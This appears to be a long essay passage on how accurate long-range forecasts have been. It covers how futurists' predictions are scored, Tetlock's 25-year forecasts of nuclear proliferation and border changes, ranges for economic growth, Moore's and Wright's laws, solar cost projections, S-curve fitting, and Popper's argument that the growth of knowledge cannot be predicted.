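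A scorer also has to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, and wondered why they were separate predictions. Kurzweil scores 50% if the halves count as two predictions and zero if they count as one.

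Futurists often give themselves high marks. One, in *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, reported being 66% correct and 22% "essentially correct". Luu mentions another who claimed five out of ten on a list that most commenters on a programmers' forum scored at zero or, at best, one.

### What scorers have to work with

Muehlhauser encountered seven obstacles to learning from old long-range forecasts, and most of them reappear in these disputes. The first is vague wording. The forecasts on the left below are precise enough to check, but those in the middle leave out details that the scorer has to supply.

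| Precise | Vague | What the scorer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| American cars will average 27–29 miles per gallon in 2000 (from 1977) | Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988 (from 1964) | How accurate a "reliable" forecast is |
| Relay satellites will carry data at gigabit rates by 2000 (from 1975) | A central data store with wide access will be in use between 1971 and 1991 (from 1964) | Whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people |
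| In 1990, 52.0% of German women aged 15–64 will be registered as employed (from 1987) | General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases will be available in 2000 (from 1964) | Whether this means one universal vaccine or several common ones |

The second obstacle is missing data, which can make even a precise forecast hard to score. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Mullins's analysts found two sources with substantially different figures, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. Another forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available figures were for other years.

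The next three problems are missing probabilities, missing baselines and weak incentives. Muehlhauser is strict about baselines and wasn't convinced even by Mullins's comparison with random guessing. On incentives, he adds that long-range forecasters rarely compete on the same questions, so nobody can tell who was better.

His sixth obstacle is that few studies can isolate the cause of a good record. If experts using one method on one subject beat amateurs using another method on another subject, the difference could come from the expertise, the method or the subject. A randomised experiment could separate these causes.

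The last obstacle is that the futurists' record may not be relevant to forecasts of advanced AI. Karnofsky thinks these should do better than the novelists' predictions, because forecasters at Open Philanthropy spent thousands of hours on the arguments, practised calibration and stated probabilities. Luu answers that a probability helps only if it comes from understanding the subject. In one of the models Karnofsky relies on, the chance of transformative AI runs from 34% if computing gets no cheaper to 88% if it becomes free. Luu thinks the model's estimate of how much cheaper it will get was a guess by somebody without deep expertise in computer hardware. His objection is fair, but it applies to one model, and careful work may still be better than a novelist's offhand remark.

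### Luu's better forecasters

Luu also tried to explain why some people predict better than others. The poor forecasters he looked at applied one or two big ideas to every subject, knew many of those subjects only superficially, and showed little sign of studying their mistakes. Some expected a favourite technology to solve nearly everything. Better forecasters, he says, knew a field in detail and were highly critical of their own errors.

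One of them is the programmer Steve Yegge, who made nine predictions in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu gave him 4.5 out of nine, and Yegge thought people had been too generous. Another is the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. The third is a group of Microsoft executives who foresaw, in memos from the 1990s, that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system.

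This is a weak test, as Luu partly acknowledges. He found no good forecasters on Wikipedia's list, so he took these from memory, and people tend to remember the forecasters who turned out to be right. He defends the choice of Yegge, whose forecasts stayed accurate after Luu had noticed him. The comparison is also uneven. Yegge was looking five to ten years ahead, while the Microsoft memos gave no dates, so Luu judged their general vision instead of counting hits. Both sets of forecasts were about computing, the easiest field to forecast in Albright's review of *The Year 2000*.

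Caplan fits the theory badly because he won mostly by taking the safe side of other people's rash bets, which requires judgement but not necessarily deep knowledge. Some of Luu's own insiders also predicted badly despite their expertise. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, whose information was as good as his colleagues' had been a decade earlier, said the iPhone had no chance of significant market share. Wise's specialists predicted their own subjects no better than other people did, which is further evidence against a simple rule that experts make better forecasts.

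Luu's advice to know the subject is still sensible. He reached it before reading most other evaluations, including Tetlock's, which he later found agreed with his. Testing the advice properly would require choosing experts and generalists before knowing their records, and asking both groups the same questions.

### Difficulty and confidence

An overall percentage doesn't show which predictions separate two forecasters. In Arb's figures, the whole gap between Asimov, the "impressive" forecaster, and Heinlein, the "bad" one, comes from 38 difficult predictions. Without those, Asimov was right 13 times out of 31 and Heinlein 18 times out of 43, which is 42% for both.

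Those difficulty ratings are suspect. Asimov and Clarke did better on predictions rated difficult than on those rated easy, the reverse of what a good measure of difficulty should produce. The samples are small, so this may be chance. But the scorers may also have rated some predictions as more difficult partly because they came true. They knew what had happened, and the top of their scale is "prescient", a word people rarely use for a forecast that failed.

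The difficulty of the predictions also affects how scorers judge Kurzweil. Luu would think more of a 7% success rate if the successes had been bold, but they included forecasts that the world economy would not collapse and that deaf people would keep using hearing implants. Armstrong called even 30% much better than chance, because the predictions were specific, although he conceded that he had no decent way to establish a base rate.

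Judging a record also requires knowing how confident the forecaster was. Asimov got about half of his difficult predictions right. That would be good if he gave each one a 50% chance and poor if he was certain, and nobody can say which he meant.

Karnofsky and Luu largely agree about overconfidence. Karnofsky thinks past forecasters were overconfident, and Luu lists excessive certainty among the most common causes of error. Their dispute therefore does little to weaken the first premise, which concerns the gap between confident language and results. They still disagree about how much attention an uncertain forecast deserves, which depends on the stakes as well as the success rate. Karnofsky would take forecasts of transformative AI seriously even if they were only as good as Asimov's.

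## How accuracy and confidence change from five years to twenty-five

The futurists gave almost no probabilities, so we can't tell from their records whether overconfidence grows as forecasts reach further ahead. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting numerical forecasts from experts on world politics, and he reported the results in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. The book contains almost no evidence about forecasts beyond five years, though people often cite it as proof that experts do no better than chance at that range.

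### What the 2005 book measured

Tetlock asked for forecasts one to 25 years ahead, but by 2005 only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due and none of the 25-year ones. Muehlhauser, who checked with Tetlock, says that "short-term" forecasts in the book cover one or two years and "long-term" ones usually cover three to five. A typical question asked whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

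Accuracy fell only a little from the short-term to the long-term forecasts. The scores Open Philanthropy published in the notes to Muehlhauser's article imply that experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points in the short term and 16 in the long term. The forecasts accounted for little of the variation in outcomes, roughly 16% in the short term and 13% in the long term. In the long term, people forecasting outside their own field did at least as well as the experts.

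Tetlock is partly responsible for the misreading. He wrote in 2015 that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which is easy to misremember as "to chance". He also co-wrote an article, quoted in Farnam Street's *the truth is that prediction is hard often impossible*, saying that most experts predicting five years ahead do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps". Tetlock and colleagues have since written that the book did not show that experts were no better than the chimps, and that it had no data bearing directly on forecasts beyond five years. The book did show that experts had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past frequencies.

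### Bombs and borders

A small side project did collect forecasts for 25 years ahead. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people about a similar list and added 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would secede. Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts after the last of them came due in 2022.

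The study's questions covered subjects that change slowly and rarely, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years. This avoided questions that forecasters were certain to get wrong, such as the name of the American president in 25 years, or certain to get right, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb.

The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The baseline is the score from giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. No forecaster could have known that share in advance, so beating the baseline takes some skill.

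| Topic | Horizon | Share that happened | Baseline | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border change | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Averaged over the three horizons, proliferation experts scored 0.034, better than the non-experts' 0.057. They gave higher probabilities than non-experts to countries that tested a bomb within 25 years (an average of 72%, compared with 52%) and lower probabilities to the others (9%, compared with 13%). Border experts scored 0.097, slightly worse than the non-experts' 0.092, though a gap that small could easily be chance.

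Forecast error grew about 2.5 times as fast per year for borders as for proliferation. Some growth is unavoidable, because more events happen in 25 years than in five, and forecasts of very rare events easily get low Brier scores. Comparing each score with the baseline removes most of this effect. Proliferation experts had about a third of the baseline's error at ten years and about half at 25. On borders, everyone had about two thirds of the baseline's error at five and ten years and nearly nine tenths at 25, so they had lost most of their advantage over the baseline.

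Calibration was surprisingly good. Across all horizons, the stated probabilities on both topics differed from the actual frequencies by only about five percentage points. However, 65% of the answers were zero, mostly for events that never happened, which makes good calibration much easier.

The evidence is also thin. Only four of the 1988 forecasters and eleven of the 1997 ones counted as proliferation experts, based on how they described their work, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The main statistical test treats 126 combinations of country, survey and horizon as separate evidence, but six of them come from Pakistan alone, so the result looks more certain than it is. The results also reflect only one course of history. For example, the experts put the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, and the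 non-experts put it at 18%. The experts scored better because there was no war, but would have scored worse if there had been one.

### How people add up risk

Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether people raised their probabilities correctly as the period lengthened. If the risk is constant, a 20% chance over five years compounds to 36% over ten and 67% over 25. On average, people's answers differed by 8 percentage points from the compounded figures and by 10 from the figures given by simple addition. Most people who started at 10% or higher raised their forecasts by less than compounding requires. Proliferation experts came closest to the compounded figures.

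A forecast that falls below the formula's result isn't always mistaken. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that a government has secretly given up on building a nuclear weapon, and that otherwise it has a 40% chance of testing one in each five-year period. The probability of a test is then 20% over five years but only 46% over 25, because each period without a test makes it more likely that the government has given up.

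The answer scale caused another problem. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and Tetlock told them to round very small chances down to zero. A 4% chance over five years compounds to 18% over 25, so someone who answered 0% for five years and 20% for 25 may have been reasoning well. But the formula, applied to the recorded 0%, gives 0% for 25 years too.

### Ranges for economic growth

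Many long-range forecasts are about quantities, where a forecaster can express uncertainty as a range with a stated probability. The simplest way to build one for average economic growth treats each year as an independent draw around a fixed average. The outcome should then fall 68% of the time within

average ± σ√(1/h + 1/T)

where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, h is the number of years ahead and T is the number of years of past data. The 1/h term covers good and bad luck in future years, which partly cancels out over a long period. The 1/T term covers the error in estimating the average from a limited past. Suppose, for illustration, that income per person has grown by 2% a year on average over 75 years, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The 68% range for the next 25 years is then about 1.3% to 2.7% a year.

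This range is too narrow if the average itself drifts. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, built ranges that allow for drift. They summarised American data from 1947 to 2014 by its average and 12 slow waves, the fastest of which repeats about every 11 years, and ignored quicker ups and downs. The slow waves show how much growth has varied from one decade to another. Less than seventy years of data contain too few of these swings to show how long they tend to last, so Müller and Watson averaged over many possible degrees of persistence. They then widened the range enough that it should be reliable for each of them.

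Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019) explain in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* that the forecast ranges from standard models are often too narrow because they ignore the chance that the model or its estimated parameters are wrong. In their simulations with persistent data, the ranges from one published method shrank so quickly as the horizon lengthened that they contained the outcome only half as often as they should have.

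*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tests six methods on about 150 years of data from as many as 18 countries. For GDP per person, Lunsford and West used each method to calculate a range for average growth from 1919 to 1943 from the figures up to 1918. They then moved all the dates forward by a year and repeated the calculation until they reached 2020. They chose 68% ranges because even 150 years of data contain too few extreme outcomes to test a 90% range.

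The table shows four of the methods, applied to variables that fluctuate around a fairly stable level, such as growth and inflation. A well-calibrated method would score 68% at every horizon.

| Method | Outcomes inside the range: 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Width at 25 years, relative to the first method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year is independent | 50% | 42% | 27% | 1 |
| Each year partly carries over into the next | 70% | 66% | 54% | 1.5 |
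| Müller and Watson's method with unknown persistence | 73% | 67% | 58% | 1.7 |
| No tendency to return to an average | 95% | 98% | 100% | 14 |

(The figures are medians over 184 tests.)

Two of the methods did well at 25 years, although their results varied considerably between series. In half of the tests of the carry-over method, the ranges contained between 53% and 78% of outcomes. Lunsford and West conclude that reasonably calibrated ranges are available for up to 25 years but not for 50. The ranking of methods was very different for interest rates and other variables that wander. The method that assumes no return to an average did best, while ranges that treated years as independent contained only 9% of outcomes at 25 years. A forecaster therefore needs to know which kind of variable they are forecasting in order to choose a suitable method.

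In Lunsford and West's data, the median carry-over for GDP growth from one year to the next was 24%. Applying this to the illustration widens the range to about 1.1% to 2.9% a year. Income per person after 25 years would then be between 1.3 and 2.0 times today's, with about a one-in-three chance of falling outside that range. A 90% range would run from about 1.1 to 2.3 times today's income. The top of that range is about twice the bottom, even though GDP growth is one of the steadier things economists forecast.

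*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared a survey of experts with Müller and Watson's approach. Its main estimate was that world income per person would grow by 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, much more uncertainty than earlier forecasts had implied. Growth within one standard deviation of that rate would make income per person in 2100 between about 2.4 and 17 times its 2010 level. Lunsford and West note that the paper did not test these ranges against outcomes. Since no method was well calibrated at 50 years, agreement between experts and a model about 2100 would not be strong evidence that either is right.

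The good results at 25 years also have limits. Each series contains at most four 25-year periods that don't overlap, and the countries went through many of the same wars and depressions. The methods assume that future swings in growth will resemble past ones, and Lunsford and West left models of structural change to later research. Their test therefore supports using these ranges for ordinary growth, including booms and disasters, but not for a rapid economic transition.

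### Ranges for AI in 2027 and 2030

People who give ranges by intuition can do much worse than these formulas. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, asked readers of his website 30 questions about what AI would be like in 2027 and 2030. For quantities, they gave ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the right answer.

The respondents' ranges were so narrow that Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, could show overconfidence before anyone knew the answers. One question asked what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. No possible answer would fall inside more than half of the ranges, although about 90% of them should contain it if the respondents were all well calibrated. Anyone unsure could have given a wider range, even "0 to 100%". Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

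People who answer a survey on a researcher's website are not typical, and some may not have thought hard about what 90% means. But they were forecasting only two to six years ahead and were explicitly asked for a range that would contain the right answer nine times out of ten.

### Which topics stay predictable

Tetlock and colleagues place their results in the dispute between Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists. The skeptics think that small accidents soon change the course of history, so any apparent long-range skill is probably luck. The meliorists expect pockets of predictability because some systems correct themselves after a disturbance. The proliferation results are hard for the skeptics to explain, because experts clearly beat a baseline set with hindsight. But the meliorists have to concede that Tetlock chose questions that gave forecasters a chance, and that expertise did not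 improve forecasts about borders.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that skeptics and meliorists both commit to numerical predictions before the next study, so that neither side can explain away results it dislikes. A skeptic might predict that expertise will make no difference beyond five years, while a meliorist might predict a modest advantage. Both would also say in advance how far a given result would change their minds. The meliorists have a slightly stronger case because their position requires only that some topics be predictable, but so far they have shown this for only one topic and a handful of countries.

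The spread of nuclear weapons may be easier to forecast than changes to borders, because scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb better than anyone understands what makes a country break up. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested bombs the next year, and North Korea followed in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues chose this example knowing the outcome, but they judge from the pattern of forecasts that many of the experts reasoned the same way. The experts were forecasting which governments would acquire a technology that had existed since 1945, and they could often see a weapons programme already under way.

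Some dated technology claims are similar, such as forecasts of military equipment already in development. A claim that depends on a method nobody has found yet is harder to judge. The forecaster has no obvious list of similar cases and no past frequency to start from, so even a comparison with the border questions may make the claim look more reliable than it is. Ranges for economic growth help little with the date, because a forecast of average growth over 25 years can be right even if nobody knew when the important changes would come.

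## When past trends predict the next twenty years, and when they do not

A technology already on sale may have decades of yearly prices to extrapolate from, unlike a method that nobody has found yet. The simplest way to use that record is trend extrapolation, which assumes that the past rate of change will continue. Forecasts based on quantitative trends had the highest success rate of any method in Mullins's data, so long-range forecasting probably has its best chance with technologies that have such a record.

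### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, pointed out that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. Researchers have since stretched "Moore's law" to cover any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. If p₀ is the cost today and μ is the average yearly change in its logarithm, the cost after t years is

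pₜ = p₀e^(μt)

With μ = −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year and 86% over twenty years.

Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aircraft, had proposed a different rule in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost depends on experience rather than time:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is the total number of units ever produced, and B and w are constants for each technology. Every doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) explains that Wright considered only aircraft of a fixed design. These aircraft became cheaper to build as workers gained experience and got better tools. The designs of solar panels and chips keep changing, so applying the law to them goes well beyond his evidence.

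Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four others on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. In hindcasts, they fitted each law to the data up to a past year, then compared its forecasts with what happened. Wright's law forecast most accurately, with Moore's law close behind. A rule combining the two laws matched past costs well, but its forecasts were so poor that the researchers dropped it.

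The near tie arises because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), then x^(−w) is e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with μ = −wg. If, for example, total output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 27%, the cost falls by 10% a year, and nobody can tell from the record whether time or experience was responsible.

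A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right. The laws would give different forecasts if production suddenly sped up or levelled off, but Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to see which law would do better. A forecaster who uses Wright's law also has to forecast twenty years of production.

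Even then, the forecaster must decide how far experience with one design, region or component lowers the cost of others. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that versions of the model with different but equally defensible assumptions about this gave materially different costs.

### How fast the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the range around a cost forecast should be. Their model treats the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

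yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year the log cost changes by the average amount μ plus a random shock n, which has standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the price by 20%, the next forecast starts from the higher price. A forecast from a straight line fitted to the whole record would instead have the price drop back to the line.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the last m years, multiply it by τ and add it to the latest log cost. As with the simplest range for economic growth, the error comes from future shocks and from a slightly wrong average. The independent shocks contribute a variance of K²τ. The average has variance K²/m, and the forecast repeats its error τ times, which contributes K²τ²/m. The variance of the forecast error is therefore

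K²(τ + τ²/m)

Take K = 0.10 and m = 20 as an illustration. One year ahead, the variance is 0.01 × 1.05, the standard deviation is about 0.10, and 1.96 standard deviations are 0.20. Since these are logarithms, the 95% range runs from the forecast divided by e^0.20 to the forecast multiplied by it, which is a factor of 1.2 either way. Twenty years ahead, the variance is 0.01 × 40, the standard deviation is 0.63 and the factor is 3.5. Half of that variance comes from new shocks and half from misjudging the drift, so even an unlimited record would only reduce the factor to 2.4. (These figures treat K as known. Estimating it from the same twenty years raises 3.5 to about 3.8.)

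Uncertainty of a factor of 3.5 matters less when the trend is steep. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K is typically about 0.10 for a technology whose cost falls by 10% a year. The central forecast after twenty years is then 14% of today's cost, with a range from 4% to 47%. A forecaster could be confident that the technology will be much cheaper but quite unsure by how much.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 hindcasts on 53 technologies, each using only six years of data. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. The likely reason is that good and bad years come in runs, so the shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. They added a parameter for this and chose the value that best matched the errors, which widens the ranges in the example:

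| Years ahead | Factor either way, independent shocks | Factor either way, shocks that come in runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 5.4 |

With this one adjustment, the model tracked the growth of the errors well at every horizon up to twenty years. That is impressive even though they chose the parameter with the same errors in view. The evidence is much thinner at twenty years than at five, however. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough to test a twenty-year forecast. Their lengths imply 121 such tests, of which 54 concern the cost of American milk. (Giving each technology equal weight made no qualitative difference to the overall result.)

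The choice of technologies also helped the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster working partway through those records could not have known which ones to drop. Of the remaining 53, 39 were chemicals. Much of the chemical data came from a book published in 1972, so it stops just before the 1973 oil shock. Farmer and Lafond reply that their data still contain several structural breaks, and that these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

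### Solar power

A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Yet the models that inform international climate policy projected that progress would slow sharply. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared what happened to the cost of solar installations between 2010 and 2020 with 2,905 projections of how fast it would fall.

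| | Fall per year | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Most optimistic projection | Under 6% | Under 46% |
| Long-run trend | About 10% | About 65% |
| What happened | 15% | 80% |

The trend also underestimated the change, but it was much closer. Modellers call their results projections because the results follow from a set of assumptions, and some of those assumptions were poor. Many models set a minimum cost for solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

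For years, official outlooks also underestimated how much solar power people would install. In one scenario with high renewable use, the International Energy Agency (IEA) had solar panels supplying 11% of the world's electricity in 2050, and later raised this to 16%. Social pressure may partly explain the low estimates. Gambhir, a researcher, told Quartz in 2021 that experts who predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years risk "getting laughed out of the room". Many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic, according to *Clean technology cost projections*.

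Solar power is a famous success, so it is not a fair test of trend extrapolation on its own. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared older forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies, some from experts and the rest from models based on Moore's or Wright's law. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary of the study by the research centre CMCC.

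Both methods overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suspect that new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which would be a structural break that neither method could predict. They also warn against concluding that models are usually more accurate than experts, since their study covered only six related technologies and forecasts of at most ten years.

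Experts may do better if asked instead how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that uses their answers to estimate how fast the technology's cost will fall with experience. In a check on three energy technologies, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

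Extrapolating the amount of solar power, rather than its cost, led to an error in the opposite direction. Farmer and Lafond calculated that if solar energy kept growing by 42.5% a year, as it had for thirty years, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They called this only an extrapolation and warned that production seems more likely than cost to deviate from an exponential trend.

By 2024 the world had 1,852 gigawatts of solar panels, according to the Oxford thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026). Running at full power day and night, they would have produced about 16 petawatt-hours a year (16 trillion kilowatt-hours), or roughly a fifth of the useful energy the world consumes. Because of night and cloud, real panels average well below a quarter of full power, so solar's share was below 5%. Even another three years of 42.5% growth would leave it short of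 20%. Extending the simple trend therefore gave too high a forecast, though the official outlooks were too low.

### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

Growth in the use of a technology usually slows as the market fills up, which gives an S-shaped curve. The standard version is the logistic curve,

Q = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, when growth is fastest. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is far larger than 1, so Q is almost exactly L × e^(k(t − t₀)). That is ordinary exponential growth, and a higher ceiling with a later midpoint produces the same early numbers. The table shows two S-curves and an exponential, all with k = 0.3. The first S-curve has its midpoint in year 20 and the second a little over two years later.

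| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 200 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 50 | 67 | 100 |
| 30 | 95 | 182 | 2,009 |

In year 10 the three differ by about 5%, which ordinary noise could easily hide. Twenty years later the largest is 21 times the smallest.

Wagenvoort measured the problem by simulating thousands of noisy S-curves with a known ceiling and fitting curves to the early part. With data up to 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate was only about 0.4 of the true ceiling, even when the fitting method suited the noise. A more common method had a better median, about 0.7, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true value. The bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve. This may help explain why forecasters who fit S-curves to young technologies often predict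 that growth is about to slow. However, the simulated technologies all followed an S-curve to the end, and real ones may stop early.

Wagenvoort, citing Baumgärtner and colleagues, notes that fitting the same kind of curve to different periods of solar data gives very different forecasts. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024) attribute unreliable energy forecasts to models that fit the past too closely and to assumptions chosen case by case.

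One remedy is to use data from technologies that have already completed their growth curves. Wagenvoort and co-authors used 120 historical cases, from medieval monasteries to mobile phones, to build forecasts that were well calibrated when tested on past data. Their 90% range for solar power in 2050 is 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year. The forecast looks about 25 years ahead, and the top of its range is 36 times the bottom, even though solar power has an unusually good record.

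Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, found that wind and solar power in individual countries grow erratically at first, then take off and accelerate only briefly, until they supply about 3% of a country's electricity. Global growth can remain exponential for longer if new countries keep taking off, so this does not contradict the long global record, but it suggests that the record may be a poor guide once most countries have passed the acceleration stage. In hindcasts, measures based on these phases were more accurate than both year-on-year trends and fitted S-curves. Jakhmola and colleagues think the fastest growth in leading countries gives a reliable upper limit for the world.

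### Trends that stopped

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, was once one of the most dependable trends in computing. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 megahertz in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, an increase of about 29% a year. At that rate, chips would have reached about 620 gigahertz twenty years later. Intel's fastest desktop chip in 2024 peaked at 6.2 gigahertz, about a hundredth of that, because faster chips had become too hot to cool economically.

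This miss would have fallen outside the range given by Farmer and Lafond's formula. The 95% range would have been a factor of roughly 28 either way, assuming the noise typical of a technology improving that fast and allowing for shocks that come in runs. The comparison is rough because Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on costs, not speeds. A method's ranges can be reliable across dozens of technologies and still miss badly on the one a particular forecaster cares about.

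Computers kept improving after 2004, partly because designers put several processors on each chip. Someone using the industry's history could have correctly forecast cheaper computing or wrongly forecast faster clocks. Even the growth in the number of components on a chip has slowed, from doubling every year to doubling every two years, as *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* reports. Over twenty years, the first rate multiplies the number by about a million and the second by about a thousand.

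Nuclear power stopped spreading for different reasons. In the 1970s it was growing about as fast as solar and wind power have grown recently, and Farmer and Lafond note that a forecast made in 1980 from production alone would have been far too optimistic. The cost trend was some warning, because nuclear electricity was generally getting more expensive, while solar power and batteries got cheaper. But for several decades, American experts' forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

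According to Way and colleagues, the inflation-adjusted cost of most technologies has stayed roughly constant. Coal, oil and gas, for example, cost about what they did 140 years ago, because better extraction methods have only offset the loss of the easiest deposits. For these, "no change" is a good forecast over many decades, though prices can swing widely during that time.

A long record of improvement is decent evidence that improvement will continue, but it does not show when a physical limit, a policy change or a better alternative will end the trend. Granger and Jeon (2007), in *Long-term forecasting and evaluation*, accept that thirty-year forecasts will mostly rest on simple linear or exponential trends, but they expect those trends to break at unknown points, eventually making the forecasts unsatisfactory.

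### What a falling cost leaves open

A cost forecast can show roughly when solar panels will reach a given price, but it can't show what people will use them for. People still have to find the uses that make sense at that price. The first practical use of solar panels, in 1958, was to power a satellite, where a very high price was acceptable.

The date of adoption is uncertain even when a technology's use is obvious. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and never became cheaper. In their central forecast, solar panels matched the competitor's price after eleven years, in 2024. Buyers might switch much earlier or later than that. They also pay for installation and perhaps storage, whose costs follow different paths. In Europe, the spread of solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars is particularly hard to project because it depends on non-technical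 factors that vary between countries, according to *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*.

It is even harder to predict a technology's effect on the economy from its price. Suppose people spend 1% of their income on a product, and its price falls by 90% over twenty years. If they keep buying the same amount, they save 0.9% of their income, which adds less than 0.05 percentage points a year to the growth of what they can afford. Any larger effect would have to come from new uses or from changes in how other industries work, which the cost record does not include.

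A rapid economic transition could also break the cost trends themselves, because factories might suddenly expand much more quickly or run short of materials.

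## Why knowing that a technology is possible does not give its date

Anyone forecasting the price of solar panels can start from panels that exist, but many long-range forecasts are made earlier, when scientists suspect that something is possible but nobody has done it, or when only a few people use an invention that might one day matter to everyone. The second premise of the argument for distrust is that the causes of past failures still operate. Testing it means finding where particular forecasts went wrong and asking whether a careful forecaster today could avoid the same mistake.

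### Discoveries that nobody has made

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that one kind of failure is unavoidable. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
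4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So "historicism", Popper's name for the attempt to predict history from its laws or patterns, fails.

Few people would dispute step 1, that the growth of knowledge affects the course of history. Thomas Malthus predicted mass starvation because he could not know what later farmers would learn about growing food. The argument depends mostly on step 2, that we cannot predict how knowledge will grow. Popper argued that anyone who could describe tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper thought neither was true of modern society.

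The usual reply is that step 2 is true of a discovery's content, but a forecast often needs much less. Someone can give an 80% chance that chemists will find a better battery material within ten years without knowing which material. Nobody in 1990 knew how engineers would design the solar panels of 2013, but the cost trend was still a useful guide. Popper would answer that a trend isn't a law and may stop when conditions change, as the trend in processor speeds did. Step 3 is also too strong. The number of forty-year-olds in twenty years depends very little on new science, because nearly all of them are already alive. Popper himself accepted predictions of what will follow under stated conditions.

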